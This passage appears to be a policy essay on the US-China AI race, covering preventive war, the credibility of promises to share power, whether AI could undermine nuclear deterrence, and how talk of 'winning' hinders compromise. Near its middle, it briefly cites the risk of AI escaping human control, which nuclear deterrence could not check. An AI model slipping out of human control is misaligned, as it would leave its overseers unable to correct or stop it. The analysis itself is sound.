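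A state also has to see what its rival is giving up. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article written with Alexandre Debs on power shifts caused by a state's own military investments. If such an investment is perfectly visible, there is no war, because a state that expects to be attacked once it starts building will not start. Preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the rival is investing. Debs and Monteiro contrast these shifts with those caused by ordinary economic growth, which scholars usually consider enough to cause preventive war but which are rarely large and rapid.

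Building a very large data centre for AI is a deliberate investment, but companies also build data centres to serve customers. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would have to limit a large part of its economy, and the rival still could not tell from satellite images how good the government's algorithms were.

### Promises made before the advantage

In the IAPS analysis of AI deterrence, Oscar Delaney applies the commitment problem to a United States that is close to superintelligence. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything it could say or do before reaching superintelligence that would bind it afterwards, because other countries would no longer be able to put pressure on it. China would also remember that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its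 core interests.

A government with a decisive strategic advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. A confrontation with China could divert resources from very rapid economic growth at home and end profitable trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would threaten American cities. If these losses and risks outweighed the gains, the government's promise to share would be credible without enforcement. But China would have to trust that the losses and risks would stay high, and American technology would presumably keep improving.

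In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with promises to share. They call the first the power shift problem. A country's behaviour today, while others can still constrain it, may reveal little about how it would behave with overwhelming power. Penalties that look large now may also become trivial. A trillion-dollar deposit would be a serious guarantee today, but a much weaker one from a country whose economy was about to grow a hundredfold.

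In the game, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. Before the rival decides whether to attack, the leader can make a promise, and it loses m if it breaks that promise. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which an aggressive leader could exploit for a gain of VD. The promise restrains an aggressive leader only if m is at least as large as VD. If VD is 100 and m is 30, an aggressive leader will break its promise and still gain 70.

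Promising to share does not show that a leading state is restrained. An aggressive one would make the same promise, since it too wants its rival to leave it alone until it has the advantage. Spending money in advance that the state can't recover is no more informative, because an aggressive state would spend it too. Breaking the promise would also bring less political punishment than usual. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries could punish the United States only if they still had some power over it.

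The second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change, although most models of signalling assume they stay the same. Governments change, and leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If each new government independently has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to exploit the advantage, the chance that at least one of five would be willing is about two in three, so China could have good reason to worry even if it is right to trust the current president.

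This is the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain. A rival might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Each doubt makes attacking less attractive. If China would lose 20 units of value by attacking preventively and 100 by losing its sovereignty, it should wait as long as it puts the chance of losing its sovereignty below 20 per cent. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it, the overall chance is 24 per cent and China should attack. If reassurance lowered China's estimate of the chance of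 abuse to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be 15 per cent and China should wait.

A promise can therefore be useful without being fully credible. It also only has to last as long as the advantage does, so a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs less reassurance than one that expects to stay behind permanently. Patell and Guest also discuss stronger guarantees, including technical limits on weapons and AI systems.

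### Whether leaders would attack

Governments do not always attack when a bargaining model implies that they should. In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask what would push real leaders towards attacking. They examine three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version that RAND published:

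- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective the available ways of preventing it are;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands it might make once it is stronger.

The expected shift and the cost of attacking correspond roughly to Δ and d in Powell's condition. The effectiveness of an attack is partly included in Powell's odds of winning. The last variable has no real equivalent, because Powell's rising state always uses its strength to demand more. Leaders who think their rival would be content with what it has may tolerate a shift that would lead to war in the model.

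The framework also helps explain why an attack is unlikely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will transform the balance of power, that force can prevent this, that the attack will not escalate into a war they would lose, and that the rival will abuse its new strength. If any of these beliefs is missing, the case for attacking is much weaker. In RAND's version, the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

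The study also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version, reaches the same conclusion. Powell's condition suggests why. A state that already has AGI would have seen what it can do, would have a lot to lose if its rival caught up, and could use the AGI to reduce its own losses in an attack and make success more likely. A state trying to stop its rival from getting AGI first would have to risk war over something nobody had yet built. Much writing on AI and war, including Delaney's analysis, focuses on attacks by the side that is behind.

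The early Cold War is a partial comparison. In 1953 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but expected to lose much of its advantage. President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different cause of war: a state attacks because permanent deterrence costs more than fighting, even though the balance of power is not shifting. If war would destroy 0.2 of the income and each side has to spend 0.12 on arms every year, at least one would rather fight. An endless race to keep AI capabilities level could create the same pressure to attack.

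The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and it came to tolerate a large Soviet arsenal. This is some evidence that leaders are more cautious than the models imply. But it is only one case, and a Soviet arsenal did not threaten to leave the United States unable to defend itself.

Delaney gives much higher probabilities than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion might suggest, but they are for different events. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States developed superintelligence alone at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. The chance of both is therefore about 42 per cent. This includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and Delaney considers missile strikes much less likely and nuclear strikes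 less likely still. War could therefore be improbable and sabotage quite likely, as one would expect from Powell's condition if sabotage would bring only small losses. Delaney then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down, which makes the probability of all three about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

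China might also fail to act because there was never an obvious moment to do so. The United States could add data centres and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, with no single step that seemed to justify an attack. As with the salami tactics in Fearon's model, a state that responded sensibly to each step could end up accepting a change it would have fought to prevent. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

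Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would start a preventive war, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders could quickly change their minds if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

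RAND's study recommends spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack would be harder and achieve less. This would reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also weaken any agreement to share power. A state that could destroy its rival's data centres could punish a broken promise while the rival was still pulling ahead. If those data centres were safe from attack, the state would have to rely more on the promise itself.

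## The view that no AI lead would be decisive against a nuclear power

James Fearon's bargaining theory is the basis for much of the case that rivals could not trust each other to share AI power, but Fearon doubts that an AI lead would be as dangerous as that case assumes. He argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state conquer a rival whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and intends the argument to cover them all.

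The chapter starts from Thomas Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons were new mainly because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To be safe from invasion, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It does not need as many weapons as its rival, or as large an economy.

North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7 per cent as many as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China. Its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country could have resisted a determined great power only with another great power's help. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, and has failed to coerce it into giving up its weapons programme.

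Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also use North Korea as an example in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have limited influence over it, so faster growth from AI would not by itself be decisive against a nuclear power. North Korea is an imperfect test because its conventional missiles also threaten Seoul. But the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States has limited influence over Russia too, at least on the matters the Russian government cares about most.

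### An auction in risk

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every serious conflict. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as how strong it is.

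Suppose a government in this auction gains v if it wins the dispute and loses N if there is a nuclear war. If it stands firm, nuclear war follows with probability r, and otherwise it wins. Its expected payoff from standing firm is (1 − r)v − rN, which is better than the zero it gets from giving in as long as r is below v/(v + N).

If the survival of the North Korean regime is worth 100 to its leaders and they would lose 100 in a nuclear war, they would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of one to stay in power. If overthrowing the regime is worth 5 to the United States and it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of only about 0.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the United States would win a contest of military strength but lose one decided by willingness to risk nuclear war. Better tanks and drones would not change either side's limit. To change the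 outcome, AI would have to reduce what the United States stood to lose in a nuclear war.

If Fearon is right, nuclear rivals have already divided the most important part of security, because each can prevent its own conquest. Both can have this protection at once, unlike AI supremacy, which only one side can have. A state that fell behind in AI would not have to trust its rival's promise to leave it alone, as long as its own nuclear weapons could survive an attack.

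The rivals would still have to bargain over trade, chips, influence and disputed territory, and the division could be so unequal that one state kept its independence but lost nearly everything else. In Powell's model, suppose that A would be certain to win a war against B, but that the war would destroy 0.9 of what they are disputing. War would be worth 0.1 to A and nothing to B, so any settlement that gave A a share between 0.1 and 1 would be better for both than war. The model does not show whether B would get most of the prize or almost none of it.

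### Who has no veto

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument gives little reason to think the others would be safe, and a state that led in AI might be able to do to them what Aschenbrenner thinks it could do to China. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. AI could also help a state seize places that a nuclear rival cares about but would not risk its own survival for. In one of Fearon's examples, China uses AI-guided missiles to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

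Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better sensors and weapons make more dangerous. That might help a country with good defences of its own, but such defences provide much less security than a nuclear deterrent. If AI instead made conquest easier, more countries would have reason to want nuclear weapons. Fearon adds that AGI might make such weapons, or at least radiological ones, easier to obtain.

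A nuclear deterrent also does not protect people from their own government. In a note, Fearon mentions research on how a head of state or the leader of an AI company could seize power with AI workers loyal to one person. Two nuclear states could be safe from each other while a small group took control of either. Fearon worries most about terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies. Deterrence works poorly against individuals and small groups who have no territory to lose.

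### Finding every weapon at once

A nuclear power would lose its veto if AI gave a rival a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five national security problems that AGI might cause, starting with the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" and then a broader change in the balance of global power. Fearon thinks neither is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack.

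A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Submarines are the hardest to find. As Winter-Levy explains, radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

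If an attack had 1,000 independent steps that all had to succeed, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the attack would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, that would rise to about 90 per cent, still leaving a one in ten chance of retaliation. A real attack would have better odds if it had spare sensors and missiles, because not every part would need to work. But spares would not help if the whole plan rested on a mistake, such as not knowing that a certain kind of hiding place existed.

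The attacker also could not rehearse the full operation against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success. The attacker could test parts of the system, for instance by checking whether its sensors can find its own submarines, but such tests would reveal little about decoys its rival had kept secret.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that the problem may be too hard for any computer. Lin (2025), reviewing the book, gives two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, and an AI needs a theory of which data to ignore, which more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Combining reports from many sensors means finding the one situation that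 explains them all. Adding even a little data can increase the necessary computation faster than a state can add computers, so the calculation could take too long to be useful for planning an attack.

Lin points out that this result applies to the worst possible cases. A computer may solve ordinary cases quickly, or find an approximate answer with far less work. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more generally that arguments from complexity ignore additional resources and the large returns a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These are good reasons to reject a proof that AI could never find the weapons. However, a state hiding its submarines would try to make the problem as hard as possible, so the attacker could not count on facing an ordinary case. An approximate answer would also be more useful to a battlefield commander than to an attacker who had to find every submarine.

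AI could also help the state that is hiding its forces. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz 2025) explains as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. A country far behind in AI could still build the much simpler countermeasures that Lalwani mentions, such as netting over roads and dummy missile launchers. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures on them.

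### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

The most detailed opposing case is Pimpale (2026), *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which argues that a disarming strike has been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. In this account, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader in AI could then carry out several enormous projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

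To find submarines, Pimpale proposes a large network of radar satellites that would detect the wakes moving submarines leave on the surface in some conditions. Other satellites would use lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Since these sightings would be temporary, underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The satellites could also look for missile launchers on land. This proposal is more concrete than the claim that superintelligence would make the oceans transparent, but each part has gaps that a submarine crew could try to exploit.

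Missile defence is the clearest test of the argument about cost. Today's defences have less than half an hour to stop warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and another decoy usually costs less to build than another interceptor. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender would win. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Decoys would still be cheaper than either.

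Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold reduction is also incomplete. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of this, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from much cheaper manufacturing, testing and components. Pimpale expects savings of this kind, since a device that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand. Even without a tenfold reduction, a state with a much richer economy might build the defences and accept the unfavourable price.

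Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. If the oceans became too dangerous, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. These measures could preserve the veto, but some would make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could explode by accident, or someone could find it during a crisis.

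### Cyberattack and partial success

Another possible route is to prevent a rival from launching its weapons without destroying them. In US Senate testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company could suddenly produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers. So many skilled programmers might find ways into the networks that carry a rival's launch orders.

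Fearon proposes disconnecting those networks more thoroughly from the outside world and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system intended to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, and the hardest to assess. Even a short interruption could give an attacker more time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

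AI could also change the bargaining without making a perfect strike possible. Many academics think that being able to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's weapons would make little difference, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long assumed that limiting the damage matters, and that losing two cities would be very different from losing 20.

The auction model partly supports the American view. Suppose that a minor dispute is worth 5 to the United States and 2 to North Korea, and that in a nuclear war the United States would lose 1,000 and North Korea 100. The United States would accept a risk of war of 0.5 per cent and North Korea about 2 per cent, so North Korea would win the dispute. If AI reduced the American loss to 100, the United States would accept nearly 5 per cent and win instead. North Korea would still accept more risk than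 the United States if the survival of its regime were at stake. A partial first-strike capability could therefore take away much of what a weaker state has while leaving it independent.

The danger would be greater if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare the time AI progress takes to produce a military advantage with the time other states need to respond. If responding takes longer, those states are vulnerable for a period. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to respond, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all. The satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build and rivals would notice them, but a sudden improvement in how the United States analysed data it already had might give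 no warning.

A state can behave dangerously merely because it fears losing its deterrent. A worried government might let junior officers launch weapons or prepare to fire on the first warning of an attack. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than the technology itself. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident in their second-strike forces. Fearon expects states to restore their deterrents if AI weakens them, but acknowledges that the effort could be costly and dangerous.

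### Unlimited powers and uncertain limits

Fearon complains that writers on AI often rescue their arguments by giving the AI another power, and calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. For example, a rival could stop AGI from hacking its launch system by disconnecting the system, but a writer might reply that AGI could brainwash the officers in charge. Fearon has no answer to that, but suspects that nuclear weapons would then no longer be among the world's five worst problems. Similarly, if AGI could build a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle in bombs, unless AGI could find those too.

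If AGI could do anything physics allows, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Assuming such power is therefore no reason to recommend a race for AGI. This is a good reply to the claim that the United States must win the race because superintelligence might do anything, but a poor one to Pimpale, who names the satellites, drones and interceptors that a leader would build.

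Fearon proposes some limits on what AGI could do, but they are not equally secure. We can safely rule out faster-than-light travel. Randomness is a less certain limit, because although an AI could not predict a general's coin flip, it would not need to predict where a submarine was going if sensors could already locate it. Fearon also expects the difficulty of coordinating large organisations to slow the work of turning ideas into weapons. This has been true of organisations made up of people, but coordination may be less of an obstacle in factories and design offices run mostly by AI.

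So Fearon's limits are partly guesses too, and the chapter often presents them that way. But a government considering a first strike has to be almost sure that it will work, so not knowing whether AI has found every submarine is a reason not to attack. The same uncertainty is less reassuring to a government that fears a first strike. Deterrence could therefore hold while the state that was behind remained frightened enough to build more weapons or keep them on higher alert.

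In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd defend planning for AGI without knowing when it will arrive or what it will do. They argue that the United States would be left "intellectually bankrupt" if it assumed AGI would not arrive and was wrong. This is a reason to look for weaknesses in nuclear forces now, but it does not show that a decisive weapon is likely or that a race is the best way to prepare for one.

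In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence, because a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. Their objection concerns the danger of AI escaping human control, on which Fearon claims no considered view. But it also applies to the military argument, since Fearon's inability to see how AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is only weak evidence that it could not.

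Rendall and colleagues leave open whether Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but conclude that a race would be dangerous either way, because the United States could lose it, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China, which does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and suggest that rivals could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason. If those methods failed, nuclear deterrence would be little help, because it works by threatening things that a government wants to keep, and an AI outside human control might not care about them.

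## The view that talk of winning makes AI supremacy look indivisible

The way politicians argue over a prize can stop them from splitting it. Some political scientists explain many disputes over supposedly indivisible territory this way. Some writers on AI fear that the United States and China are making the same mistake by describing AI as a race that one of them must win. If so, governments could make AI power easier to share by talking about it differently.

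### How a justification can rule out compromise

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim to it. The process has four steps:

1. Politicians choose justifications that will win support at home or put pressure on their opponents.
2. These justifications appeal to some groups and alienate others.
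3. The politicians come to depend on the groups they have won over, and can no longer admit that the other side's claim has any merit.
4. Both sides arrive at the negotiations with claims that no settlement could satisfy.

In a summary in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard adds that most of these politicians are pursuing ordinary political advantage. They are not trying to start a conflict and do not foresee where their actions will lead.

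Goddard's main example is Ulster, in the north of Ireland. In the late nineteenth century, Irish nationalists campaigned for Home Rule, which would have divided sovereignty by letting a parliament in Dublin run Ireland's domestic affairs while Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom. But the movement also needed supporters who wanted to leave the United Kingdom. The historian Kelly (2014) describes how many leading activists blurred the difference between Home Rule and separation. That helped hold the movement together, but it also gave Ulster's unionists, who wanted to stay under British rule, reason to see a limited parliament as the first step towards independence. Goddard concludes that Ulster became indivisible because of how politicians fought for support over Irish self-rule, and that this was not inevitable.

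A small change to Powell's model shows when this kind of talk would matter. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B. Suppose a leader who has promised to accept nothing less than the whole prize would lose political support worth 0.15 by agreeing to a split.

| Who has made the promise | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|
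| Neither leader | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| A's leader only | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Both leaders | 0.63 | 0.47 | None |

If only A's leader makes the promise, a deal is still possible and A gets a larger share. Each leader therefore has a reason to sound uncompromising, but if both make the promise, no split will satisfy them both. This happens whenever the two political penalties add up to more than the share of the prize that war would destroy, which is 0.2 here. If war would destroy half of the prize, the same promises would still leave many splits that both would accept.

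Words can also make compromise easier. Charli Carpenter, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, gives the example of Tuzla, a Bosnian city that avoided major ethnic clashes during the Yugoslav wars. Its mayor described the residents as citizens of one city rather than members of rival groups, and they accepted this.

### Sacred places and old disputes

In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), Ron Hassner compares a shrine to the baby in the judgment of Solomon, which would have been worth nothing to either woman if the king had cut it in half. Believers regard any attempt to divide a shrine, or even to change its status, as sacrilege.

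The best-known case is the site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary. At the Camp David summit in July 2000, negotiators discussed several ways to avoid deciding who should have sovereignty over it, including suspending the question indefinitely, assigning sovereignty to God and dividing the management of the site, or entrusting it to an international religious council. Another American proposal would have given the Palestinians "upper" sovereignty over the mosques and Israel "lower" sovereignty over the remains of the Jewish temples beneath them. According to MEMRI (2000), a research institute that follows Middle Eastern media, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat rejected this proposal. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, would discuss the American ideas only once the Palestinians had accepted them.

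Israeli and American participants later said that this dispute had blocked a wider agreement. INSS's *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2019), a review from an Israeli research institute, reports that the Israeli negotiator Amnon Shahak thought a deal was feasible on every other issue. President Clinton recalled that the two sides differed little over how to administer Jerusalem and disagreed only about sovereignty. They could not divide sovereignty over the city's holiest site, even though they could share the running of the city. Two governments might similarly agree on how to inspect data centres and which military uses of AI to forbid, but not on which of them should lead.

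Hassner's work on long-standing territorial disputes may be more relevant to AI supremacy than his religious explanation of indivisibility, which is unlikely to apply because AI supremacy is not sacred. In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner (2006) asks why states often cannot settle such disputes over land of little strategic or economic value. He finds that as a dispute ages, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole, define its boundaries more clearly and find it harder to accept a substitute.

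On this account, the dispute over AI is still at an early stage. People disagree about what would count as AGI, and "winning" may mean having the best models, the most customers or the strongest army. This vagueness allows a settlement in which each side can say that it did well. The dispute would become harder to settle if both governments agreed on a single definition of winning, such as building the first superintelligence, and treated anything less as defeat.

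### Chechnya and Tatarstan

In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) gives rhetoric a smaller role. She argues that war is likely when an ethnic minority demands independence and the state regards the territory as indivisible. States take this position when they fear that letting one region leave would encourage others to follow, so they sometimes fight for land that costs them money.

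In the early 1990s Russia faced demands from two of its republics, Tatarstan and Chechnya. Tatarstan's population was 48.5 per cent Tatar, only slightly more than the Russian share, and 68 per cent of all Tatars lived elsewhere. Tatarstan's leader, Mintimer Shaimiev, said in 1992, "I never talked of independence or even of separation." He bargained mainly over economic matters such as taxes and oil revenue, and in February 1994 Russia and Tatarstan signed a treaty.

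Chechens made up about 70 per cent of Chechnya's population. Soviet leaders had deported most Chechens in 1944, and more than a quarter of those deported had died. Chechnya's leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, declared independence in November 1991, and Russia went to war to stop it in December 1994.

Toft argues that resources cannot explain why Russia treated Tatarstan and Chechnya differently. Both republics were important to the oil industry, but Russia let Tatarstan sell half of its oil and refused even to negotiate such terms with Chechnya. Chechnya produced less than 1 per cent of Russia's industrial output and was a drain on the budget. President Boris Yeltsin instead warned parliament of a "possible domino effect" on other republics. He later wrote that his Security Council had unanimously agreed that losing Chechnya "would be the beginning of the collapse of the country". Brookings (2016)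 also identifies precedent as the main argument in both Russian presidents' case for war, but notes that some observers suspected personal interests in the Chechen oil trade.

Toft's comparison suggests that leaders' language may depend on their circumstances. Shaimiev had good reason to be moderate, because he had many Russian constituents and could not claim to speak for most Tatars. Dudayev led a large majority that remembered the deportation. The comparison therefore does not show that milder language would have prevented the war in Chechnya.

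The fear of setting a precedent also applies poorly to AI. Toft argues that this fear almost never matters in a country with only two ethnic groups, such as the former Czechoslovakia, because once one group has left, there is no other to follow it. The United States and China are by far the largest powers in AI, so if one accepted parity with the other, few other states would be in a position to demand the same.

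### Powell's reply

Powell discusses all three scholars in his paper on commitment problems. He accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but denies that this explains war. However stubborn the two sides are, both would prefer a lottery to a war. The obstacle is that neither can trust the other to abide by the result.

The example of the two uncompromising leaders supports him. No split would satisfy both, but a lottery would give one side the whole prize, so only the losing leader would have to break a promise. If A had a 57 per cent chance of winning the draw, then after allowing for the political penalty, A could expect about 0.51 and B about 0.34, which is better than each would do in a war.

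In *Constructing Indivisibility*, Goddard (2009) objects that rational-choice theories assume indivisibility away. She argues that it can be a social fact even when it is not a physical one. She also criticizes scholars who attribute it simply to ethnic or religious identity, because politicians use identity strategically.

These positions can be reconciled. A split can be self-enforcing, whereas a lottery works only if the rivals trust each other to honour the result. Uncompromising talk that rules out every split therefore leaves only bargains that depend on trust. Powell is right that a commitment problem is then the obstacle to peace, but the talk may have created that problem.

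### The language of the AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing and of somebody winning. They thought talk alone could make it harder to cooperate and easier to neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether China is in a race to superintelligence.

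The US government now uses the language of winning in official policy. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards for AI and gain "broad economic and military benefits". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes this prediction and calls AI "the defining competition of the 21st century".

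Yet much of what these writers want to win is divisible. American Global Strategies wants the United States to win "the race for global adoption", which means persuading foreign governments and companies to use American chips and models. Two countries can easily divide a market. The consultancy expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market, and it opposes heavy-handed attempts to slow China down. Control over global standards is harder to divide, but competing standards can also coexist.

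Other Americans have used the language of winning to mean something harder to share. In a late 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies use a lead in AI to isolate their worst adversaries, who would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei would share the benefits of AI once the contest for power ended. Yet in 2017 he had warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

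*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, includes both of Amodei's statements in an account of how the race became a self-fulfilling prophecy. American policymakers came to believe that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. From October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Huawei and other Chinese companies worked to build a domestic supply chain, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek kept improving their models, which made the two countries look even more like rivals in a race.

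The essay warns mainly about what each government might do if it believed the other was ahead. Nobody will know exactly when a company has reached AGI, so a government might attack data centres because of a mistaken guess. China might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American developers were getting close to AGI.

This plausibly explains how talk of winning could start or speed up a race, but rivals can also race for a prize that can be divided, as companies do for market share. The sequence of events is also less clear than the essay suggests, because China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI five years before the American chip controls.

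### Whether Chinese officials describe the same race

China's State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan for AI, and set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in 2023, instead emphasises that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Neither document describes a threshold that would let the first country to reach it dominate the rest.

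Outside observers disagree about what Chinese leaders think. American Global Strategies claims that the Chinese Communist Party sees winning the AI race as a way to replace the United States as the leading power, but quotes no Chinese official to support this. The Cairo Review essay argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. It adds that Chinese officials know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies.

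The official documents are weak evidence for either reading. A government that wanted supremacy might not announce it, and a country that is behind has good reason to call for equal rights whatever it would do with a lead. But the documents do show that China's public position leaves room for compromise. They contain no promise to finish first in a race to superintelligence that a Chinese leader would have to retract in order to accept parity, whereas an American president who had promised to win would find parity harder to explain.

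### The talks of September and November 2026

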